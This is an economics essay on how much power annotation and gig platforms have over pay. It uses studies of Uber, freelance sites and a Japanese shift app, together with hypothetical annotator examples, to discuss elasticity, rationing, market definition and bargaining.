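Many economists would find a markdown of 50% hard to believe in a market that people can enter within days. If a platform pays more than the going rate, newcomers arrive until the extra earnings disappear. If it pays less, workers gradually leave for other platforms or jobs. Over time, the platform faces a nearly horizontal supply curve, so η is very large and the markdown is close to zero.

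In *The Ruble Collapse in an Online Marketplace*, Horton (2021) argues that this describes many online markets, because entry is easy, workers need little specialised equipment, and twice as many workers can produce about twice as much. Multi-homing strengthens the argument, because workers can move between platforms even if the supply of labour to the whole industry is limited.

Horton studied a large freelance site that pays in dollars. Between January 2014 and January 2015, the price of a dollar rose from about 33 to 63 rubles, which nearly doubled the site's pay in rubles. The number of Russians applying for jobs in a week rose from 623 to 1,480, and hires rose from 92 to 234. A 10% rise in the dollar against the ruble increased Russian applications by about 14% relative to those from eight other countries. Hourly pay in dollars barely changed, so the newcomers found work without noticeably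 undercutting other workers.

Research on Uber's fares supports the same conclusion. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, found that when Uber raised fares, drivers' hourly earnings rose at first, and drivers began to work more. Higher fares also deterred passengers, so drivers spent a smaller share of their time carrying them. In an earlier version of the paper, *Labor Market Equilibration*, hourly earnings returned to their previous level within about eight weeks. If few people had been willing to drive more, earnings should have stayed higher.

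Neither study measures η for one platform cleanly. When the ruble fell, every site that paid in dollars became more attractive to Russians, so they had no new reason to leave one such site for another. The measured response therefore omits most of the substitution between sites and probably understates η. On the other hand, real wages in Russia were probably falling, which may have pushed people to look for work online whatever the site paid. An elasticity of 1.4 is also far from infinite and would imply a markdown of 42% under the simple rule.

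In the Uber research, logged hours may overstate the increase in labour supply, because higher fares could lead drivers to leave the app open for longer while they do something else. Still, if the elasticity stayed at 0.5 or 1 for long, a quick return of earnings to their old level would be hard to explain.

### Slow entry and quick experiments

Horton's data contain both a high elasticity and a low one. Among Russians who had used the site before the collapse, the elasticity of hours for those who worked was only 0.16. Newcomers accounted for most of the growth. Caldwell and Oehlsen made their pay offers only to people who already drove for Uber, so their estimates leave out newcomers.

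A hypothetical platform has 1,000 annotators. Each month, 10% leave and 100 people join. The platform then cuts pay by 10%. Existing annotators reduce their hours by 1.6%, in line with Horton's figure, and the number joining falls to 70 a month. The rate of leaving does not change.

| Time since the pay cut | Annotators | Fall in hours supplied | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.16 |
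| One month | 970 | 4.6% | 0.46 |
| One year | 785 | 23% | 2.3 |
| Eventually | 700 | 31% | 3.1 |

A week-long experiment on existing annotators would give an η of 0.16 and a markdown of 86%, whereas the eventual figures are 3.1 and 24%. A one-week raise also complicates the estimate because people may bring forward work they would have done the following week.

Which elasticity affects pay depends on how far ahead the platform plans. A platform that expects to recruit for years has reason to worry about future applicants, but one that needs to finish a six-week project may care mainly about the annotators it already has. The low short-run elasticity more accurately describes how those annotators respond to pay.

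### Estimating Uber's power without drivers' hours

A longer-run estimate comes from Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, which avoids the problem of measuring hours on each app. Fisher infers η from Uber's commission and fares. In the model, the platform does not set a wage. It chooses the price p that passengers pay for an hour of transport and the share θ that drivers keep. Drivers earn money only while carrying passengers, so their hourly earnings also depend on utilisation x, the fraction of their working time they spend doing so:

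w = p × θ × x

The model then works as follows:

1. Drivers supply H(w) hours to the platform. This includes choices that logged hours miss, such as how readily they accept the platform's trips when they have another app open.
2. Passengers demand D(p, x) hours of transport. They want fewer rides when the price rises. They also want fewer when utilisation rises, because fewer drivers are free and waits are longer.
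3. Drivers and passengers come and go until utilisation equals D/H.
4. The platform chooses the price and the drivers' share that give it the most profit, taking these reactions into account.

The most profitable share for drivers is

θ = (1 − τ) × (a/b) × η/(1+η)

Here τ is the part of the fare that goes to taxes and transaction fees, a is the percentage fall in demand when utilisation rises by 1%, and b is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1%. The last factor is the same as in the simple wage rule. The price that passengers pay does not depend on η, so in this model Uber does not pass on to them the gains from its power over drivers.

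Fisher's inputs are public figures for Uber from around 2017. The commission was 34% of the fare, including the booking fee, and an hour of transport cost about $44. Insurance, taxes and similar costs took about 18% of the fare. The remaining input comes from price experiments by Hall and colleagues, in which utilisation after six months had fallen by about 1.4% for each 1% rise in fares.

These figures imply strong competition for passengers, with a/b at about 0.84. With τ at 3%, drivers would receive about 81.5% of the fare if Uber had no power over them, but they received 66%. Dividing 66 by 81.5 gives 0.81, and η/(1+η) equals 0.81 when η is about 4.3.

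Under the simple rule, the markdown would be 19%. Fisher estimates that Uber's power lowers drivers' hourly earnings by 15%, a smaller loss because fares and utilisation would also differ in a competitive market.

#### What a commission cap would do

Fisher simulates a cap that lowers the commission by 15 percentage points. The drivers' share of each fare rises by 23%. Uber responds by raising fares by almost half, which drives away passengers and leaves drivers waiting longer. After these changes, drivers' hourly earnings rise by 14%, or about $2. The 14% is approximate because the calculation uses elasticities that hold for small changes, and this change is very large.

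A minimum rate for time spent with passengers works less well in the model, because Uber meets it mainly by raising fares. When Seattle introduced such a rule in 2021, Uber raised prices by 40% and reported that earnings per online hour fell by 10%, close to the 11% fall the model predicts. That is encouraging, but Uber has an interest in the result, and the comparison tests the model's passenger side more than its estimate of η.

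#### What the estimate depends on

Fisher's η is sensitive to costs and commission. It would be 2.4 if costs were 13% of the fare and the commission 39%, but 11.6 if costs were 23% and the commission 29%. Fisher considers the second combination implausible, but it would reduce the markdown to 8%.

The method also assumes that Uber chose the commission that gave it the most profit. If Uber instead kept the commission low to attract drivers while it was expanding, the low commission would be wrongly attributed to competition, and η would be overestimated. Fisher replies that Uber's losses before 2023 came largely from other activities, and that a firm with high fixed costs can make a loss while setting profitable prices.

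The estimate of 4.3 is much higher than the 0.47 to 1.0 from the pay experiments. Most of the gap is probably because drivers have more time to adjust and new drivers can join, since Uber's commission depends on how drivers respond over months or years. At an elasticity of 4.3, drivers still earn noticeably less than they would if the supply curve were flat.

### How many annotators use several platforms?

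There is little evidence on annotators. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), by the research group DiPLab, identified 11 major platforms in use there, including Appen, Clickworker, Toloka and Remotasks. Survey respondents named others, such as Outlier. Workers in Egypt can evidently look for tasks on several platforms, but this list does not show how individuals divide their hours among them.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) gives partial evidence of workers using several platforms. It reports where workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Toloka had previously taken part in longitudinal studies, which call the same people back over time. About 9% of the experiences reported by Mechanical Turk workers had been on Prolific, while 36% of those reported by Toloka workers had been on the other two sites. These figures leave out all other kinds of task, so they probably miss many people who use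 several platforms. Mushro's Latin American survey counted second jobs, but those may have had nothing to do with annotation.

Even a reliable count of annotators with several accounts would not show how readily they would switch platforms. Caldwell and Oehlsen cite a drivers' blog for the claim that three quarters of drivers worked for both Uber and Lyft. They also cite the study behind the 93% figure, in which Uber drivers earned nearly all their ride-hailing income from Uber. Most drivers may therefore have had a second platform available but seldom used it. The same could be true of annotators, and an unused account still matters if its owner would use it after a pay cut.

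### Admission tests and project training

A Boston driver could use the same car and skills to drive for Lyft. Joining typically required some online paperwork, a background check and a vehicle inspection. Annotation platforms may require subject tests, and a new project may require hours of training on instructions that are useless elsewhere.

Suppose an annotator earns $20 an hour on platform A. Platform B offers $22 for a 40-hour project, but she must first spend six unpaid hours on tests and training. She would earn $880 for 46 hours, or $19.13 an hour. Platform A can therefore cut her pay to just above $19.13 without giving her a financial reason to move, even though platform B advertises $22.

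An annotator who has qualified on both platforms can respond to much smaller differences in pay. A platform's labour-supply elasticity, η, is an average across its annotators, weighted by their hours. If 30% of hours come from people who are ready to work elsewhere, with an η of 3, and the rest come from people with an η of 0.5, the platform faces an η of 1.25 and the markdown is 44%. If the rival closes and everyone's η falls to 0.5, the markdown rises to 67%.

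The Lyft result should therefore carry over to annotation in direction, but probably not in size. A second platform makes annotators more responsive if they can start work there soon. If qualifying takes weeks, or the second platform has no suitable project, its effect on η may be small.

The argument for flat supply applies best to general marketplaces with simple tasks and open registration. It applies less well to platforms that admit only qualified people, because higher pay may attract many applicants but few who meet the requirements. Recruitment may still respond strongly to pay over a year or two, as people acquire the skills or hear about the work.

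Fisher's method would need more adjustment for annotation platforms, because a large AI developer can negotiate with a platform, whereas Uber passengers pay a posted fare and cannot bargain. A wide gap between what the client pays and what annotators earn could reflect the platform's power over clients, its power over annotators or high costs. Fisher's calculation can isolate power over annotators only if researchers can measure the platform's costs and its power over clients.

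Multi-homing also puts less pressure on clients than on platforms. Since Amazon appears to buy from many data firms, an annotator who leaves one of them for another may still be working for Amazon. Her move limits the first platform's power to cut her rate, but Amazon may not lose any labour.

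## What changes when work comes in short, rationed bursts?

An annotator can switch platforms only if the other one has tasks. Clients' orders arrive in batches and run out, so people willing to work at the posted rate may find nothing to do, which economists call rationing. Rationing makes the labour-supply elasticity, η, hard to measure, because a platform's records show how much work people did, whereas η describes how the amount they are willing to do changes with pay.

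### More annotators than tasks

Let S(w) be the amount of work that people want to do at pay w, and D the amount that clients have posted. The amount completed is whichever is smaller:

completed work = min(S(w), D)

Suppose clients post 1,000 tasks and 3,000 people each want one. The platform raises pay by 10%. If the true η is 2, about 3,600 people now want a task, but they still complete only 1,000. A regression of completed tasks on pay gives an elasticity of zero, and would do so whether the true η were 0.1 or 20. Under the simple rule, an η of zero implies a markdown of 100%, while the true η implies 33%.

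The platform could also cut pay by 10% and lose no output, since about 2,400 people would still want the 1,000 tasks. If η stayed at 2, it could cut pay by about 42% before the queue disappeared. The simple rule does not describe this power over pay, because it applies to employers that stop hiring when more labour would cost too much. This platform stops because it has run out of orders, so an extra annotator would bring in no extra revenue. If it pays more than it needs to fill its orders, it must have another reason, such as getting careful work, finishing quickly or keeping people available for the next project.

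Many platforms probably alternate between too few tasks and too many. If workers queue for tasks in 70% of weeks, a true labour-supply elasticity (η) of 2 is measured as about 0.6, which gives a calculated markdown of 63%.

The error can also go the other way. A client in a hurry may send a larger order and pay more per task. If the order grows from 1,000 tasks to 1,300 while pay per task rises by 10%, the regression gives an η of about 3, even if nobody's willingness to work has changed.

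Randomising pay breaks the link between pay and orders, but there are still fewer tasks than people who want them. Suppose the platform raises pay by 10% for half of its annotators. About 1,800 people in that half want a task, compared with 1,500 in the other. If the platform hands out the 1,000 tasks at random among everyone who wants one, the better-paid half gets about 545 and the other half 455, which gives the correct estimate of η, about 2. But if tasks go to whoever clicks first, the better-paid half may also watch the page more closely and take a larger share, making the estimate too high. If the platform limits everyone to a few tasks, the gap between the halves shrinks and the estimate is too low.

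Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing an outcome that does not depend on the number of tasks.

| Outcome | Does a shortage of tasks limit it? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a guaranteed offer of work | No | It covers only the work on offer |
| Applying to a platform or project | No | Applying may cost little and lead to no work |
| Logging in | No | People may stop checking a page that is usually empty |
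| Hours worked | Yes | |
| Tasks completed | Yes | |

Logged-in time was a good measure of labour supply in *Uber vs. Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2017), an experiment with Uber drivers in Boston. Logged-in time included waiting, but drivers seldom waited long between trips. When higher pay led drivers to work more, the fares they took per hour barely changed, so there were enough passengers for the extra hours. If an annotation platform's task list were empty, extra logged-in time would add no work, and tasks completed per hour would fall.

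### Matching on a Japanese shift-work app

Jobs and workers can also miss each other when there are plenty of both. Economists describe this with a matching function, which relates the number of hires H to the number of people looking, U, the number of vacancies, V, and the efficiency of the search, A:

H = m(A × U, V)

*Nonparametric Estimation of Matching Efficiency and Elasticity* (Kanayama and Otani, 2024) estimates this function for Timee, a Japanese app on which businesses in food, retail and logistics post short jobs. Workers can take a job without an ordinary hiring process. Between December 2019 and December 2023, workers filled about 80% of the vacancies. A 10% increase in vacancies raised the number of matches by 7% to 11%, while a 10% increase in active users raised matches by only 2% to 3%.

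If an annotation platform worked the same way, a 1% pay rise that attracted 2% more people would raise completed work by only 0.4% to 0.6%. A researcher who measured labour supply by completed work would estimate η at about 0.5 when it was really 2.

The figures for Timee are rough. Kanayama and Otani count an active user once a month, however many jobs that person takes, but count every vacancy. This probably makes matches look less responsive to users than they are. They give no standard errors, and their separate estimates for Tokyo, Osaka and Aichi are much closer together, at 0.3 to 0.8 for users and 0.4 to 0.6 for vacancies. The study did not examine pay, and it is better evidence that demand can drive matches than for any particular estimate.

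### Unpaid time and the effective wage

When tasks are scarce, people spend time looking for them. If an annotator earns $20 for each paid hour but spends 40% of her working time unpaid, she earns $12 an hour overall. With h for paid hours and S for unpaid hours:

effective wage = w × h/(h + S)

That share is realistic. *Task search and labor supply in the platform economy* (Cantarella and Strozzi, 2026) uses a June 2021 survey of internet users in nine EU countries. Platform workers in the survey reported working an average of 22.1 hours in a usual week, of which 12.9 were paid. The other 41% went on searching, waiting and other unpaid tasks. Their ideal was an average of 19.7 paid hours, so many of them seem to have had less work than they wanted. Small online jobs were the most common type of online work in the survey, which also covered drivers, couriers and skilled freelancers.

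The unpaid tests that make it harder to switch platforms also lower the effective wage, especially when projects are short. If a test takes two hours and an annotator passes one in three, a project with 12 hours of work at $20 an hour pays her $13.33 an hour on average, not counting time spent waiting.

Unpaid time reduces what annotators earn, but it does not by itself increase the markdown. Suppose a paid hour of work brings the platform $30 and the annotator receives $20, a markdown of 33%. If 40% of her time is unpaid and produces nothing, an average hour of her time brings the platform $18 and earns her $12, so the markdown is still 33%. Comparing the $12 with the $30 would wrongly give 60%, because the $12 is averaged over all her time and the $30 covers only paid hours. The platform may still benefit from unpaid waiting, since a large pool of idle annotators lets it finish urgent orders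 quickly. If it pays only for completed tasks, it has little reason to keep the pool small.

A pay rise can also lengthen the wait between tasks. An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, studied a Seattle rule that raised delivery drivers' pay per task. Drivers spent no less time on delivery apps, but they were idle for longer and their monthly earnings did not rise. An and colleagues suggest that the higher pay attracted more drivers, who competed for the same deliveries until expected earnings returned to their old level.

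This affects which wage to use when calculating η. Suppose a platform raises its rate from $20 to $22 and newcomers reduce the paid share of each annotator's time from 60% to 55%. The effective wage rises only from $12.00 to $12.10, or 0.8%. If people offer 1.6% more hours, the elasticity is 0.16 when measured from the posted rate but about 2 when measured from the effective wage. Using the posted rate therefore understates how strongly workers respond to changes in what they actually earn.

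### Do workers put in more hours when tasks are scarce?

Longer waits lower the effective wage, so one might expect people to give up and do something else. Cantarella and Strozzi found that they worked slightly longer. They separated the effect of waiting from the effect of the pay rate with the regression

log(h + S) = α₁ × log(effective wage) + α₂ × log(w) + controls

If two people have the same w, their effective wages can differ only because they spend different shares of their time unpaid. The coefficient α₁ therefore measures how total hours respond to changes in the effective wage that come from searching and waiting, while α₂ measures the response to the pay rate itself.

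The estimate of α₁ was about −0.2, meaning that when extra searching lowered the effective wage by 1%, people spent about 0.2% more time on platform work. In a second version of the model, Cantarella and Strozzi compared each person's actual hours with the hours that person ideally wanted. This removes stable differences between people, such as how much they like to work. The result was almost the same. It was also similar for online workers who do not control their own pay, the group that most resembles annotators on a specialised platform.

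People hardly responded to the pay rate itself. The second version gave an elasticity of −0.05, and +0.09 in a check for errors in reported hours.

Cantarella and Strozzi attribute the difference to reference dependence, meaning that people judge their earnings against a target or an expectation. Someone who hopes to earn €100 in a week may keep searching after a slow start because stopping would feel like a loss. Someone used to waiting may also see it as a normal part of the job rather than a pay cut.

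The response is much too small to keep earnings at a fixed target, though. Suppose an annotator spends 20 hours a week on the platform and is paid $20 an hour for 12 of them. If the paid share of her time falls by a tenth, from 60% to 54%, she would have to work 22.2 hours to keep earning $240. At an elasticity of −0.2, she works about 20.4 hours and earns about $221. Her paid hours fall from 12 to 11, and she spends more time waiting for work.

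A more basic difficulty is that unpaid hours appear on both sides of the regression, since they increase total hours and reduce the effective wage. Suppose two annotators each find 12 hours of work at the same rate, but one spends six hours searching and the other 12. The second has a third more total hours and a quarter lower effective wage. Comparing the two gives an elasticity of −1, even if neither would change her hours in response to a slow week. Errors in reported search time have the same effect.

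Cantarella and Strozzi acknowledge that reporting errors would affect both versions of their model. To check, they recalculated the effective wage using typical hours for people in the same country and occupation. The estimate stayed at about −0.2, but its standard error was 0.13, which does not rule out zero. They also found that personal characteristics did not predict how long people searched, which makes it less likely that the result reflects differences between types of worker. Still, a survey taken at one point in time is weak evidence of how individual workers react when tasks become scarcer.

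They conclude that platforms have "substantially greater monopsony power than previously estimated", because workers put in more hours when searching takes longer and barely change their hours when rates fall. But they measured each person's total hours across all platforms. If a worker moved all her hours from one platform to a better-paid rival, her total would stay the same even though the first platform had lost her completely. The near-zero response to pay is therefore closer to a market-level elasticity than to the η facing one platform. The survey does support the narrower claim that scarce tasks may not drive workers away quickly, which would let platforms recruit more people than they can keep busy.

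### Temporary raises

In the Boston experiment, Angrist and colleagues offered 1,600 drivers a fee-free week like those Caldwell and Oehlsen also analysed. Drivers who accepted worked about 35% longer, and the elasticity was about 1.2. In later weeks, when drivers had to pay in advance for a lower fee, the estimates reached 1.8. The whole distribution of hours shifted upwards, and there was no sign that many drivers stopped early after reaching a target. This does not directly contradict the European survey, which was mainly about waiting.

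Angrist and colleagues interpret the figure of 1.2 as an intertemporal elasticity, which measures how much people shift work towards times when it pays better. Suppose an annotator normally works 20 hours a week. Her platform offers a 10% bonus for one week, and she works 24 hours that week and 17 the next. The elasticity is 2 if we count only the bonus week. Over the two weeks, her average pay offer rose by 5% and her hours by 2.5%, so the elasticity is 0.5.

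When a raise is permanent, a worker has no lower-paid weeks from which to move hours. The raise also makes her better off in the long run, so she may choose to work less. Estimates based on temporary raises therefore tend to overstate how much existing workers would respond to a lasting change, which makes η too high and the estimated markdown too small.

The bias may have been modest in Boston. Drivers who knew their fee-free week was coming did not cut their hours the week before, and hours did not fall the week after. Some of the extra time may have come from other jobs, or from leisure spread over many weeks. Only about half of Uber's drivers were still active a year after starting, so even a permanent raise would have had a limited effect on their lifetime income. The same is probably true of people who annotate for a few months.

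### Short-run and long-run supply

A brief raise also leaves little time for newcomers to join or for workers to change employers, which makes η too low. Langella and Manning (2021), in *The Measure of Monopsony*, describe the delay with a simple equation. An employer's workforce N in one period consists of those who stayed from the last period plus new recruits:

N(t) = (1 − q) × N(t−1) + R

Both the quit rate q and the number of recruits R depend on pay. In a workforce of stable size, recruits replace those who quit, so both groups are a fraction q of the total. A 1% raise changes recruitment by η(R)% and quitting by η(S)%, and in the first period the workforce grows by

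q × (η(R) − η(S))%

The part in brackets is the long-run elasticity. If it is 5 and 20% of workers leave each month, the elasticity in the first month is only 1.

In *Estimating labour market power*, Bassier and Manning (2025) found that the long-run elasticity in British data was several times the short-run one. They noted that a standard regression of employment on pay gives a mixture of the two. Estimates from separations and hiring match the long-run figure and contain no information about the short run.

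The model of Langella and Manning also shows how much an employer's planning horizon affects pay. Let β be the weight that the employer gives to next period's profit, from 0 for an employer that ignores the future to 1 for one that values it fully. The most profitable wage then satisfies

(MRP − w)/w = [1 − β × (1 − q)] / (q × long-run η)

With a quit rate of 20% a month and a long-run η of 5, an employer with a β of 1 has a markdown of 17%, the same as under the simple rule. The markdown rises to 38% at a β of 0.5 and to 50% at a β of 0, where the short-run elasticity applies.

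A platform with a six-week project has a low β, so a long-run elasticity would understate its wage-setting power. A week-long experiment would overstate the wage-setting power of a platform with steady orders.

High turnover narrows the gap. If all annotators choose afresh at the start of each project, q is 1 and the model gives the same markdown for every β. This assumption fits a marketplace for small tasks better than a platform whose annotators have built up a record they want to keep.

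### Why project work breaks the doubling rule

Doubling the separation elasticity works only for an employer of stable size, but an annotation project may recruit hundreds of people in a week and dismiss them all two months later.

Suppose 3% of a platform's annotators quit each month by choice, and a 1% raise reduces these voluntary departures by 2%. Another 12% leave each month because their project has ended, regardless of pay. The raise lowers total departures from 15% to 14.94%, a fall of 0.4%. Doubling this gives a labour-supply elasticity, η, of 0.8 and a markdown of 56%. Using only the voluntary departures gives an η of 4 and a markdown of 20%.

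If well-funded projects both pay more and last longer, the bias is in the opposite direction. Departures are then rarer where pay is higher, even if no annotator cares about pay, so the estimate of η is too high.

Removing project endings from the data would help, provided the platform records why people left. But many annotators never formally leave. Their tasks stop, and they may return when the next order arrives. If a researcher counts anyone inactive for a month as having left, a gap between orders looks like many resignations.

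The doubling step would still be doubtful after that correction, because annotators do not only move between employers. Many recruits to a large new project may be new to annotation, and when orders fall sharply across the industry, people leave without joining a rival.

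## What changes when a speciality has few buyers and few workers?

A platform that needs people to label photographs can recruit beginners within days. If it needs doctors who can check radiology reports in Polish, the number of suitable people hardly changes from one year to the next, and only two or three firms may want their work. The labour-supply elasticity each firm faces then depends on its share of the market and on how its rivals react. Pay may also be negotiated rather than posted, because a specialist who is hard to replace can ask for more.

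### Where does the market end?

An employer's share of the market depends on how the researcher defines that market, and annotation has no obvious boundaries. Skill is one possible boundary, since a client may accept any doctor or insist on a radiologist. Language is another, though many Polish radiologists can check English reports while few British radiologists can check Polish ones. Country matters if patient records must stay in the European Union, or if the client wants doctors with a local licence. Some projects also admit only people with a security clearance, which can take months to get.

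The relevant market for assessing a platform's power over pay consists of the other jobs its current annotators would take. The people who could replace them matter less. A Polish radiologist's market may therefore include English-language annotation and extra hospital shifts. Contract terms that keep her from working for rival platforms would shrink her market.

The table shows a hypothetical platform's share under four definitions.

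| Market | Platform's monthly payroll | All buyers' monthly payroll | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation of Polish radiology reports | $60,000 | $100,000 | 60% |
| Annotation of any Polish medical text | $75,000 | $250,000 | 30% |
| Annotation of medical text in Polish or English | $200,000 | $2 million | 10% |
| All paid work for doctors in Poland | $75,000 | Hundreds of millions | Under 0.1% |

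One way to choose the market's boundary is to imagine that a single owner controlled every buyer inside it and cut pay by 5%. If so many annotators would leave for work outside the boundary that the cut would lose the owner money, the boundary is too narrow. Competition authorities use this kind of test for mergers, but it requires an estimate of how many people would leave.

Researchers with national data usually rely on official categories instead. Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey (2022), in *Labor Market Power*, define a market as one industry in one American commuting zone. The average market has more than 100 firms, but a few of them account for most of the pay. Weighted by payroll, the average market is as concentrated as one with nine equally large firms. Industry categories would fit the Polish radiologist badly, because they would probably group her annotation work with labelling for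 self-driving cars and separate it from hospital work.

### From an employer's share to its elasticity

In the model that Berger and colleagues developed, larger employers have more power over pay. Caldwell and colleagues give the formula for an employer that accounts for a share s of the market's payroll:

η(s) = 1/[(1−s)/η + s/ψ]

On the right, η is the elasticity facing an employer with a negligible share. It measures how readily workers switch between employers in the same market, while ψ (psi) measures how readily they move between this market and others.

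If the employer increases its labour by 1% while its rivals' labour stays unchanged, total labour in the market, weighted by pay, grows by s%. The employer grows by (1−s)% relative to the market, which takes a pay rise of (1−s)/η%. Drawing the extra labour into the market takes a further rise of s/ψ%. The elasticity is 1 divided by the sum of these two rises, which gives the formula.

With an η of 6 and a ψ of 0.5, an employer with 10% of the payroll must raise pay by 0.35% (0.15% plus 0.20%) to get 1% more labour, so its elasticity is 2.9 and its markdown is 26%. An employer with 60% of the payroll must raise pay by 1.27% (0.07% plus 1.20%), so its elasticity is 0.8 and its markdown is 56%.

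Assuming a constant elasticity is unreliable in such a market. If the platform with a 10% share took over its rivals' contracts and reached 60%, a markdown calculated from its old elasticity would be less than half the true one. Average elasticities are also misleading. In a market with one platform at 60% and four at 10%, the average elasticity is 2.4, which implies a markdown of 29%. The payroll-weighted average markdown is 44%, because the large platform accounts for most of the payroll.

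The values of η and ψ also depend on how the market is defined. Within Polish radiology annotation, jobs are similar and doctors can leave for other medical annotation, so both values may be fairly high. In a wider market, jobs differ more and workers have fewer alternatives outside it, so both are probably lower. A researcher who kept η at 6 and ψ at 0.5 while changing the market's boundary could get a markdown anywhere between 14% and 67%.

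### How rivals react

The formula assumes that rivals keep their amount of labour constant. When one platform cuts pay, its rivals do not take on the annotators who want to leave. They cut their own pay until they have as much labour as before. The firm-specific elasticity in its strict sense instead keeps rivals' pay constant, as does the nested-logit model. With the same workers and the same preferences, that gives

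η(s) = (1−s) × η + s × ψ

| Share of payroll | Elasticity if rivals keep their labour constant | Markdown | Elasticity if rivals keep their pay constant | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 6.0 | 14% | 6.0 | 14% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 26% | 5.5 | 16% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 42% | 4.4 | 19% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 56% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 67% | 0.5 | 67% |

Rivals' reactions make no difference to the markdown of a very small employer, but they double it for an employer with a 60% share. A short pay experiment that no rival notices would measure the elasticity with rivals' pay held constant. But a platform setting its rates for the next two years may expect rivals to follow, and the experiment would then understate its wage-setting power.

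The evidence is mixed on whether employers react when a competitor raises pay. After the American veterans' hospitals raised nurses' pay, nearby hospitals raised theirs by about 0.13% for each 1%, and the model of Berger and colleagues gives a similar figure of 0.11%. *Identifying Labor Market Power* uses Brazilian procurement auctions that end at a random moment, so that chance decides between close bidders. Winners grew and raised pay, and competing employers in the same area then raised theirs, mainly when the winner had a large share of the local labour market. Caldwell and colleagues, however, cite research by Derenoncourt and Weil in which other local employers did not change their pay after large low-wage American employers adopted their own minimum wages. Even a very large retailer may employ only a small share of an area's low-wage workers, which would make the findings compatible.

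Competitors' reactions also complicate estimates from demand shocks. Using changes in state corporate taxes, Berger and colleagues found that employment responded less, relative to pay, at firms with larger market shares. For small firms, the measured elasticity was about 2. Adjusting for competitors' responses with their model raised it to about 10, which lowers the markdown from 33% to 9%. The adjusted elasticity depends on whether the model correctly describes how firms compete.

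Buyers can also collude on pay more easily when there are few of them. Two platforms that each had a 30% share and fixed their rates together would have the power of one with 60%. Caldwell and colleagues mention documented cases of collusion among technology companies, but nobody knows how common it is.

Platforms that serve the same client may change pay together without an agreement. Suppose four platforms each employ a quarter of the Polish radiologists who annotate, and all four sell to one AI developer. Under the first formula, each platform faces an elasticity of 1.6. If the developer lowers the price it pays all four and they pass the cut on to the radiologists, the developer faces only the market-level elasticity of 0.5.

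### When specialists bargain

If only a dozen doctors can do the work, one departure removes 8% of the labour, and which doctor leaves may matter a great deal. The elasticity is also hard to estimate with so few workers. Suppose half the doctors accept the usual rate and 60% accept a rate 10% higher, which is an elasticity of 2. An experiment would need about 400 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

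A platform in this position has less reason to post one rate for everybody. Suppose an hour of annotation is worth $150 to it, and three doctors would accept no less than $60, $90 and $120. If it must post a single rate, $90 is the most profitable, because it hires two doctors and gains $120 an hour in total. It would gain only $90 by hiring one doctor at $60 or all three at $120.

| How the platform and the doctors set pay | Hourly pay | Doctors hired | Average markdown |
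|---|---|---|---|
| The platform posts one rate | $90, $90 | 2 | 40% |
| The platform offers each doctor the least she will accept | $60, $90, $120 | 3 | 40% |
| The platform and each doctor split the gain equally | $105, $120, $135 | 3 | 20% |

Labour supply is the same in every row. Caldwell and colleagues note that, in general, pay under individual bargaining can fall anywhere between the worker's next-best option and the MRP. The elasticity describes how those options vary among workers, but a researcher also needs to know how the two sides divide the gain. In this example, posting a rate also leaves the third doctor unhired, although her work is worth more than she would charge.

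Scarcity helps a doctor bargain only if the platform needs her more than she needs it. The one available specialist in children's scans may be able to ask for much more than an average label is worth if a client's deadline depends on her. But if only one platform buys such work, her best alternative may be a hospital shift that pays less. Many people also never try to bargain. Caldwell and colleagues cite German evidence that most firms are willing to pay equally productive workers different amounts, but that many workers do not negotiate even with another offer.

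### When workers name the price

On some freelance sites, workers propose their own hourly rate. Stanton and Thomas, in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied about 170,000 hourly jobs that buyers posted on one such site between January 2008 and June 2010. Workers were plentiful there. In an average month, about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs, and buyers hired 1,100 of them.

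The relevant elasticity in this market is that of demand. It measures how much a worker's chance of getting the job falls when she bids 1% more. If it is ε and the worker bids to maximise her expected gain, the simple rule has a mirror image:

bid after fees = ε/(ε−1) × cost

Her cost includes the value of whatever else she could do with the time. Stanton and Thomas estimated an average ε of 4.84, at which she would charge about 26% more than her cost.

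A simple comparison of bids and hires would give the wrong ε, because workers with impressive portfolios can bid high and still get hired. Stanton and Thomas therefore used two instruments. The first was the exchange rate. When the rupee rises against the dollar, a job that pays in dollars is worth less to an Indian worker relative to local work, so she bids higher. The second was the number of early applications to other buyers' similar jobs in the same week. When those jobs attract many applicants, a worker has less chance of finding other work on the site, so she bids lower. Neither instrument should affect how good a worker is at the job, and applicants' qualifications hardly varied with either.

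The estimated total gain from an hour of work was $4.24. Buyers received $2.27 of it, measured against not hiring on the site. Hired workers received $1.97, or 46%, measured against their cost of about $7. Including the platform's 10% fee in the total would lower the workers' share to a little under 40%.

Workers kept this much for two reasons. Buyers saw them as different from one another, and a typical difference between their profiles mattered as much to buyers as a 38% difference in pay. Buyers also looked at only 18 applicants on average, usually the earliest, so each worker competed with far fewer people than had applied. When Stanton and Thomas assumed that buyers considered every applicant, their estimate of hired workers' markup over cost fell from 28% to 20%.

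These figures depend on the assumption that workers bid strategically, which a 2023 survey of 113 workers on the platform supports. Only 10% always submitted the same bid. On their last hourly job, respondents earned 24% more than the lowest rate they would have accepted beforehand, or 38% more after weighting the sample to resemble the site's workforce. Applicants who were never hired gained nothing and lost the time they spent applying. Subtracting the estimated value of all applicants' application time leaves about $2 million of the workers' total gain of $4.5 million.

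An annotator on a platform that posts the rate can accept $90 or refuse it, but she cannot use a better record, or the fact that the client has read only a few applications, to negotiate $100. If she would have worked for $60, she still gains $30 an hour, so posted rates can also leave workers with a large share of the gain. The 46% does not translate into a markdown because it measures how workers did compared with their alternatives, whereas a markdown compares their pay with the value of their work.

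### When each person gets a different offer

A platform could also make the offers itself and vary them by worker. In the example with the three doctors, the average markdown is 40% both when the platform posts one rate and when it offers each doctor her minimum. But under individual offers, the markdown is 60% for the doctor with the worst alternatives and 40% and 20% for the other two, a difference that a single figure for the market doesn't show.

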